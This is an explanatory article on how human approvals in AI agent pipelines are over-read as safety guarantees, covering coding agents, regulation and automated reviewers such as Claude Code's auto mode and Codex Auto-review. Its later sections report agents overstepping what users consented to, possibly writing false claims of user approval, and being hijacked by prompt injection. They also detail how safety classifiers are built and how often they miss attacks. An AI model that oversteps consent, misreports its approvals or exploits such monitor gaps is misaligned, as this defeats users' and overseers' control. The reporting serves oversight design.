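# How Human Sign-Offs in AI Agent Pipelines Are Mistaken for Safety Guarantees

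## What a human sign-off in an agent pipeline records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser, email or a command line. In an agent pipeline, agents, ordinary programs and people hand work to one another, from the first request to the release of the result. At set points the pipeline stops until a person clicks "Acknowledge", allows a command, approves a code change or signs a release, and the system records what the person did. A sign-off is any recorded act by which a person lets work proceed.

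Companies have good reason to want human sign-offs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can delete files, leak private data and make unauthorised payments. The usual answer is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who helps run the system by checking, correcting or making decisions. But other agents, deployment programs, managers and auditors later consult the record of the sign-off, and they often take it as evidence that the work is safe when the person meant only "I saw this" or "you may take this step".

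### Where people sign off

Most of the detailed evidence comes from software development, where coding agents now write much of the code. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the documentation of four coding agents and divided the process from task assignment to deployment into nine events. A person can sign off at several of them.

The smallest sign-off is a person's answer to a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action while the agent works. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the company's documentation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the same command-by-command approval as the default in Manus, Copilot CLI, Cursor and Windsurf. New interactive Claude Code sessions now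 normally start in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions and the person sees few prompts.

Some agents also write a plan and wait for approval before they edit anything. In Claude Code, a developer who picks "Yes, and use auto mode" both accepts the plan and gives up the chance to approve each edit. Another option accepts the plan but keeps the prompts for individual edits.

When the code is ready, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase. A reviewer looks at the changed lines and approves, comments or asks for more work. Manji (2026) notes in *Who Approved This?* that an approval on GitHub records an account, a revision of the code, a state and a time. Many teams add a merge gate, a rule that lets a change into the main version only after it has the required approvals and passes the required tests. Before agents, the person who approved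 a merge on GitHub typically also held the login that carried it out. *Guarded Commits* (2026) observes that in an agent pipeline, the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead without the person's approval.

Release comes last, when a person lets the merged code run on the live system that customers use. Devin, another coding agent, asks for explicit approval before every deployment through its own hosting feature, and GitHub lets a team name reviewers for each deployment. For three of the four tools, Farrag and Saber found no documented artifact showing that a deployment had taken place.

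### Five claims

A person who signs off might mean any of five things:

1. Receipt: I received this.
2. Understanding: I read and understood it.
3. Permission: I permit this action.
4. Correctness: I judge the work correct.
5. Acceptance of risk: I accept the risk that remains, or I call the work safe.

An acknowledgement records only that someone received something. An authorisation permits a particular action but does not establish that the action is safe. Assurance is a statement that something meets a stated standard of safety or correctness, backed by evidence that a click can accompany but cannot provide.

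No claim on the list implies the one below it. Pilots use different words for receiving a message and understanding it. "Roger" means "I have received all of your last transmission", and a pilot should not use it to answer a yes-or-no question, according to the US Pilot/Controller Glossary as quoted in *Roger and Wilco*, Touring Machine Company's page for private pilots. "Wilco" means that the pilot received the message, understands it and will comply. Understanding also takes more than having had the text on screen. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) requires being able to reconstruct, in the time available, what goes into a decision, what it changes and how it could plausibly fail.

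A sign-off records permission only if the person agrees to the action and has the authority to allow it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to open a document may still lack authority to send it to anyone. Claude Code's auto mode is similarly strict. If it blocks a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, typing "you can force-push" does not lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval then covers only that push unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

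People often permit an action because they do not yet know whether the work is correct, as when they approve running the tests. Even a successful run does not establish that the work is correct. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, a pass in continuous integration, the automatic checking of each code change, shows that the syntax is valid, the program builds and the existing tests succeed. It does not show that those tests are sufficient, that the design is sound or that the change does what people wanted.

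Correct work can carry risk too. A database change may meet its specification exactly and still freeze the order table for ten minutes on the busiest day of the year, and the engineer who judged it correct may have no authority to accept that outage on the company's behalf. Some sign-offs explicitly accept risk, the last claim on the list. In an *authorization to operate*, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary, a senior official lets an information system run and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals and to the nation. The official relies on an agreed set of security and privacy controls and need not have read any of the code. A claim later in the list therefore doesn't imply the earlier ones, since people can permit work or accept its risk without having examined it.

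### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. No real company or incident lies behind it.

An agent at an online shop prepares a database change that copies the delivery status of every order into a new column and then deletes the old column. The agent sends an engineer a four-line summary that ends "all tests pass", with a single "Acknowledge" button underneath. The engineer reads two of the lines between meetings and clicks the button. The click records only that the engineer received the summary.

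1. The pipeline's log has one field for human responses, and the field takes two values, "approved" and "rejected". The logging program stores "approved". This adds permission. It also loses the fact that the engineer saw a summary and never saw the database commands.
2. A second agent, which handles deployments, finds "approved" beside the change number and runs the change on the live database. This adds scope. Even a real approval might have covered only a merge, or a trial on a copy of the data, and nothing in the field mentions the live system.
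3. Another program assembles the release note from the log and turns "approved" into "human reviewed". This adds understanding, and for most readers some correctness as well, since people take a review to mean that somebody looked for faults.

A manager who reads the note may assume that the change must be safe because a person reviewed it. The next morning, the invoicing program fails because it still looks for the old column. The company checks who approved the change and finds the engineer's name.

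Nobody in this case lied. Every component worked as designed, and each change of wording looks like tidying up. Much of the distortion comes from the two-value field, which has no option for "I saw the summary".

Romanchuk and Bondar describe a similar error in a schematic program that searches an agent's output for the text "tests: pass" and treats a match as proof that the tests ran. The text may summarise a real test run, or the agent may have written it without running any tests. The summary in the constructed case could pass such a check whether or not any test had run.

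### How a sign-off comes to claim too much

In the example, most of the problems arise after the engineer approves the action, when later readers infer more than the engineer recorded. Problems can also arise before approval, if the approver examines less than the record implies, or during the action, if it does more than the approval covered. These faults can occur together, but they have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

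Several terms describe approvers who examine too little. Rubber-stamping is approving as routine, without the examination that the approval implies. Romanchuk and Bondar call it "ritual review", in which the reviewer's decision no longer depends on the reviewer's understanding. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering many similar requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Both are possible causes of rubber-stamping, and either can occur without the other. Fatigue builds up over a long session, while automation bias can mislead a fresh reviewer on the first request of the day.

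Romanchuk and Bondar add a non-psychological cause, which is that agents can produce decisions faster than people can properly verify them. While the agents stay within the reviewer's capacity, the reviewer can engage with each decision. But agents can multiply their output by working in parallel, whereas reviewing capacity grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. Once output far exceeds that capacity, people keep approving decisions but rely on proxies such as a green tick from the automatic checks. The argument rests on assumptions and the paper offers no measurements, so it cannot be used to determine whether a given team has reached that point. A high approval rate is not enough to determine this either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe,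 routine commands.

A sign-off leaves the same record whether or not the reviewer was careful. Farrag and Saber give an example from GitHub, where they say a control "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement". When Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, opens a pull request, the automatic workflows by default wait until a person with write access clicks a button to approve and run them. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the button works even if they haven't.

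*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which close attention would not have helped. Each involves a "coverage gap", an effect of an approved action that the approval record does not mention. In one run, an agent working on Vite, a tool for building websites, asked to install the project's software packages, and the driver program that ran the session approved the exact command. The installation then ran another script and wrote a file to the project folder. The record named the command accurately but omitted the file. Nothing about this was malicious, and the command would have done the same thing if a person had typed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve the term "authorization failure" for gaps where a policy fixed in advance would have required a different decision if the missing effect had been visible.

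Later readers can misread a sign-off even when the approver was careful and the action stayed within bounds. Programmers who exchange code as patches use formal tags to record different kinds of involvement. According to guidance hosted by Gerrit, a code-review system, "Signed-off-by" means that a person helped to write the patch or passed it along, while "Acked-by" means that a person has at least reviewed it and indicated acceptance. The guidance adds that people who merge patches sometimes convert an informal remark that a patch looks good into a formal "Acked-by". That may reflect what the speaker meant, but the claim that the speaker reviewed the patch comes from the person who merged it. Software makes similar conversions without any judgement. At the fintech startup Manji describes, the merge gate counted approvals "with one precondition" as ordinary approvals.

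GitHub's audit log, which lists who did what across an organisation, can lead to the same mistake. A pull request shows whether a reviewer approved or only commented, but Farrag and Saber found that the audit log records both as the same event with the same fields. Anyone who counts those entries as approvals may therefore be counting comments. They also found that the log has no field for what the reviewer assessed.

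Sometimes a person's decision does not even control whether the action happens. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of whether agents act after a yes and stop after a no. Seven of 300 paired approvals never led to finished work. Four public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, carried out the protected action after the person pressed "Reject".

### Four positions

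People who have thought about these failures disagree about what to do with sign-offs. Four positions cover most of the ground:

- People should approve an agent's consequential actions, because somebody with authority must be able to stop the work and answer for it, a principle that the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems by requiring the organisations that use them to assign oversight to competent, trained people.
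- An automated reviewer, meaning a model or program that allows or blocks actions in a person's place, should take over routine prompts, as Anthropic has arranged in Claude Code, and leave people the few decisions that deserve study.
- Software should bind each approval to one exact action or version, so that, as *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes, a changed target, value or state cancels it.
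- Approval duties wear down the attention and skill they depend on, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, and then leave the blame with the person who clicked.

Requiring human approval depends on people examining what they approve, at least when it matters. Anthropic and Mitchell et al. both doubt that people do this over long runs of approval prompts. Anthropic hands the prompts to a classifier, while Mitchell et al. want developers and employers to protect the reviewer's attention, for instance with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and prompts that make the reviewer think before agreeing.

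A separate question is whether an approval covers the effects of the approved action. This matters most to advocates of binding, since even a careful reviewer can't assess effects that the request leaves out. What later readers infer from the record matters most to those who value human approval for accountability, because a record that doesn't distinguish a judgement from a click is poor evidence of either. Automated review has the same problem, since someone will eventually read a classifier's "allowed" as "safe".

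Better design might keep an approval's meaning clear. *Guarded Commits* would store each approval as a typed record, with defined fields that software can check against the pending action before letting it run. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools help, but argue that no interface alone can cure the fatigue of a long session or make up for a reviewer who lacks the skill to judge the work.

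## The case for requiring a person's approval

Requiring approval lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, which is useful even if they don't catch every mistake. A log can show who deleted a customer database, but reading it won't bring the data back. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, reserves its strictest approvals for payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders, which are all hard to reverse. The argument assumes that a refusal stops the action, which four public n8n workflows did not ensure.

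A person may also know things that the agent cannot find out, such as that marketing has planned a sale for the hour the agent picked for maintenance. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow built around this idea at a large industrial software company. An agent drafts architecture documents, which explain how the parts of a system fit together and why. Human reviewers then check each draft, add references that the agent cannot reach, and sign an approval table. On the researchers' rubric, the agent's drafts scored 100% for completeness but 79% for traceability, which includes linking a design to the requirements behind it.

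Thirteen practitioners each spent half an hour regenerating a document with the agent, and in interviews afterwards 11 of them rejected agent output that no human had reviewed. The more the agent had to infer beyond the repository, the less they trusted it. The sample is small, the first author built the workflow, and wanting review doesn't show that review works. One participant warned that polished drafts might tempt reviewers to skip checking them.

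Evidence from before coding agents links engaged review to better software. McIntosh and colleagues, cited by Farrag and Saber, studied three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK) and found that components whose changes drew little participation from reviewers had more defects after release. This is a correlation, and it supports discussion rather than approval alone, because the researchers counted changes approved without discussion as low participation.

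The remaining argument is about accountability. Farrag and Saber use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which requires somebody who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. An agent cannot answer to a forum in this way, and its operator may avoid doing so by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. If approval is required, a person with the authority to refuse is identified in advance. Contracts alone don't identify a person, because the terms of service of AI coding tools generally make the customer responsible for the output, and the customer is often a company with thousands of employees. Critics answer that the person named may have had little control and merely absorbs the blame.

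### What the rules ask for

Some laws and audit standards require only a person's signature, while others require that the person be able to intervene or that they actually influence the result.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result, and stop the system safely. These abilities do not require anyone to approve each output, and approving every output would not satisfy the article if the approver had no means of stopping the system.

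The article comes closest to requiring a sign-off in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Before the organisation using the system acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

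These duties do not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system already in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore still lack an official technical standard for effective oversight. Farrag and Saber also point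 out that the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk, so Article 14 usually does not apply to an agent's pull request.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, human involvement in a decision counts only if the person has actual influence on the result. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has explicitly consented. Organisations outside the exceptions have a motive to add a person who clicks "approve", but regulators' guidelines, available from Romania's data protection authority at dataprotection.ro, say that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without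 any actual influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The GDPR may change. In October 2026, the member states' governments agreed their position on simplifying EU data protection rules, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but that position is not yet law.

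Britain has already rewritten its version. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. The new text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make many such decisions, with tighter limits on those using sensitive data, but they must tell the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

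For now the most detailed account of "meaningful" is a draft by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- take into account the data on which the decision rests.

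The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The draft also asks organisations to record how the person took part, not just a name and a time. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

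As with permission prompts, a high approval rate does not show whether a company meets the EU test or the British one. Both tests concern decisions about people, so they cover an agent that rejects a tenant but not one that renames a database column. For ordinary software changes, the pressure to record approvals often comes from customers who want to see a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, the company should authorise, test and approve changes to its software, data and infrastructure, but the criterion does not specify who must approve them or how closely they must review the changes.

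CC8.1 itself also does not require separation of duties, the principle that people should not approve their own changes. The principle appears in other criteria, such as CC6.3 on access rights, and in the controls a company writes for itself. If the company's control reads "a second engineer approves every pull request", the auditor typically samples changes and checks each for the second engineer's approval, so a signature can be enough to pass.

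Agents make it easier to create a false appearance of separation of duties by accident. When an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves the result, the record shows two accounts, but only one person was involved. Of the four coding tools Farrag and Saber studied, one bars its agent from merging its own pull requests. Another tool's documentation describes an agent that can approve changes below a risk threshold, which a person sets once.

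### Who approves the release of a frontier model

AI developers also require approval for a much larger decision, whether to release a new model. Their safety frameworks place that decision near the top of the company:

- **OpenAI.** Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the release decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can reverse it.
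- **Anthropic.** Under the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model stays below a dangerous level of capability or, if it may not, whether its safeguards meet the required standard. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, before going ahead.
- **Google DeepMind.** The Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 names no individual. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, a corporate governance body must find the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, adequate before general release.

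Companies revise these frameworks often, and later versions may assign the decision differently.

In these 2025 texts, approval means that the company considers its safeguards adequate for a short list of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, not that the model is safe in every use. OpenAI's version explicitly includes accepting the remaining risk. The approvers have an advantage over a developer answering permission prompts because they decide rarely and have written evidence in front of them. But separation of duties is weaker here than at many merge gates, because at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive who approves the release is also responsible for the company's revenue.

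### An approver is not necessarily an effective one

The main objection to all these rules is that a company can meet a duty to have an approver by appointing one, whether or not that person would notice a bad decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the abilities that Article 14 expects of overseers, including interpreting outputs correctly and deciding when not to rely on them. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but checking whether the overseer would know when to press it is much harder, because it requires showing the overseer realistic errors and counting how many they catch.

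Existing practice partly supports the objection. The ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Farrag and Saber found a similar gap in contracts for coding tools. The terms oblige users to check the output, but no record in the documentation the researchers collected shows that a user has done so. Cursor's terms, for example, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates suggestions itself and records the result as an approval.

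Defenders of human approval can accept most of these criticisms. They blame careless approvals on the number of requests and the poor information that comes with them, and they want companies to ask for approval less often and tell reviewers more. AWS writes, "Routing every agent action through human review produces rubber-stamp approvals."

### Fewer and better-informed approvals

AWS recommends risk-tiered approval, in which the agent pauses only for actions above a set level of risk. It works as follows:

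1. The company sorts the agent's operations into tiers. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Unusual timing, frequency or location can also affect the tier.
2. Fixed rules assign the tier. A language model may suggest one, but the rules must check its suggestion, because hostile text in a request could persuade the model to call the request low-risk.
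3. Before anyone gets a notification, the software saves the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences. The reviewer sees all of this in the place where they approve or refuse.
4. The workflow waits. In one of AWS's designs the reviewer answers in an approval application, and only that application holds the credentials to restart the workflow.
5. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to another reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.
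6. The log stores the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation.
7. The company periodically looks for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusts the tiers.

The online shop in the constructed example would have fared better under this scheme. Deleting the old column would have put the change in the strictest tier, and the engineer would have seen the proposed deletion instead of a four-line summary with an "Acknowledge" button. The engineer might still have approved it. AWS wants reviewers to see potential consequences, but an agent that never checked the invoicing program could not have warned that it still used the column. The agent's written reasoning may not help much either, since Anthropic's research suggests that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

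AWS also allows standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead without a new request. Because the reviewer is judging those later actions in advance, the approval has to be narrow, covering a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and the company must be able to audit and revoke it. Riskier operations either don't qualify or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS rules out approvals that cover every future operation of a type with no limit on the parameters, because they take people out of that whole class of decisions.

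Some systems also let reviewers do more than approve or reject. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets them edit a proposed action. One AWS feature returns the proposed call to the application, where a person can change its parameters or add missing context. A reviewer who knows that the agent picked the wrong customer can correct the name instead of rejecting the request and hoping for a better one.

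OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, launched in 2025, had three levels of control. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Other arrangements let people monitor an agent and step in when needed, review its actions in batches, or use another AI model to help with the checking. Companies can also loosen approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's framework for agents would keep human checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and for limits set by the user.

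AWS reports no measurements of whether reviewers catch more errors under its scheme. The best evidence would be reviews that changed an outcome. Much also depends on how a company decides which approvals to keep. AWS sorts mainly by the kind of operation and the resource it affects. Klatt and colleagues would keep every draft under review but focus on what the agent had to infer because it could not find it in the repository. The two methods can give different results. Saving a design document looks like a low-risk write, but the document may rest on a wrong guess about how the company's systems work, and engineers may build on that guess for months before anyone requests a high-risk approval.

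## The case for replacing routine prompts with automated review

Sorting an agent's actions by risk reduces the number of approval requests, but somebody still has to answer the rest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents now offer a second AI model that can answer most of them. People then set limits before the work starts and save their attention for rare, serious decisions. The reasoning is that anyone who answers similar requests hundreds of times a day will stop checking them.

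Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in a June 2026 interview with The Register, a technology news site, that people who approve agents' actions become less attentive over time. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he draws on the idea of "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. For example, an emergency room nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects approvers to do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

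That is only an analogy, but Anthropic's usage figures fit it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Attention may not explain the whole gap, since a plan gives a developer more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

Many users also find ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy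 of the agent with protections turned off.

In practice, the alternatives to automated review are therefore hurried clicking through prompts and no checks at all. Automated review may do worse than a person who reads every command carefully. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that for such a person the switch is "arguably a regression".

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier, in this case a language model that Anthropic has instructed to allow or block actions. In the design that Anthropic described at launch, an action goes through these steps:

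1. Claude Code compares the action with its allow rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Claude Code suspends broad rules, including any that allow every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, since developers can review them later through version control.
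3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and tasks for other agents. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage goes over the same material and reasons step by step before answering. This clears most false alarms.
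5. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In an unattended run, where there is nobody to ask, the program stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, the commands and requests the agent is trying to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive but false claim that the user had already approved the action. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the tool outputs, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It caught the most when given only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

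Attackers can also plant instructions for the agent in tool outputs, such as web pages and file contents, which is called prompt injection. A separate filter scans these outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Withholding the outputs from the classifier makes some actions harder to check. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

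Under the classifier's rules, an action counts as authorised only if the user asked for it or approved it. A request to "clean up old branches" does not cover deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to make the fix. The classifier also has to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script contains.

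More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs or deploying to production. Some rules have exceptions, and a clear request from the user can override many of them. By August 2026 Anthropic had added "hard denies" that no request can override. A user who wants to send company secrets to an outside server has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

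Claude Code runs its classifier two extra times when Claude gives part of a task to a subagent. The first check comes before the handoff, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison. Within the subagent, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a classifier given only the subagent's messages would treat every task as something the user had requested. The second check comes when the subagent finishes and covers everything it did, in case a web page hijacked it along the way. If the second check finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but does not discard them. The deployment agent in the online shop had no such check and took "approved" from the log.

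### What the tests found

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use but somewhat less safe. On ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, the 20-block limit would send a session back to manual approval after roughly 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, and after roughly 5,000 with both stages. But the second stage releases some actions that the first had rightly stopped. The share of simulated data leaks that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full system missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped, mostly because it misjudged what the user had consented to.

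Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in everyday use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they are much higher than the rates in ordinary use. Anthropic also did not assign people to one mode or the other. Some engineers switch to manual approval when they work on production systems, where a mistake can do the most damage, and that alone could raise the manual figure. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoided this problem by having people and auto mode review the same dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked far more of them.

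Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks Anthropic had not seen, so the classifier probably had not just learned Apollo's examples. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, the 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

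Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's equivalent. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. The safeguards made more difference for OpenAI's model, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when it ran with full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

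### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. It also stopped charging those customers for the classifier's extra computation. Large organisations and customers using Claude through cloud providers still had to switch auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organisations.

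Productivity is a large part of the appeal of automated review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. Zhou had earlier built a similar system, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

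Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is unsurprising and less informative than the cases where they still want a person to approve actions. Zhou uses auto mode for all coding but goes back to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's pull request. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

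### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. At launch, the user was still the default reviewer, so developers had to choose the automated one.

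Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stops to ask the user about the other three.

OpenAI and Anthropic give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check where "job abc123" came from, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. But it also reads text that an attacker or a persuasive agent may have written. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs using the same underlying model, so it is unclear which is better.

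Codex also interrupts the agent after the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it if the company's policy forbids such actions.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of simulated cases in which the agent overstepped and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. To measure convenience, OpenAI checked how often Auto-review approved requests that employees had approved, and the rate was about 99%. That shows it rarely interferes with users' work, but it is not evidence of safety, since Trębacz and colleagues themselves say that users approve commands without fully understanding them.

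### Limits set in advance

A sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary by making the dangerous action impossible. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or remove all restrictions (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). The Codex sandbox now enforces the user's limits on files and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*).

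OpenAI combines several such limits for its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, run without approval. Administrators set the strictest requirements, which employees cannot override. Setting these rules is also a kind of sign-off, in which a person approves a boundary once, with time to think, and the software applies it to thousands of actions.

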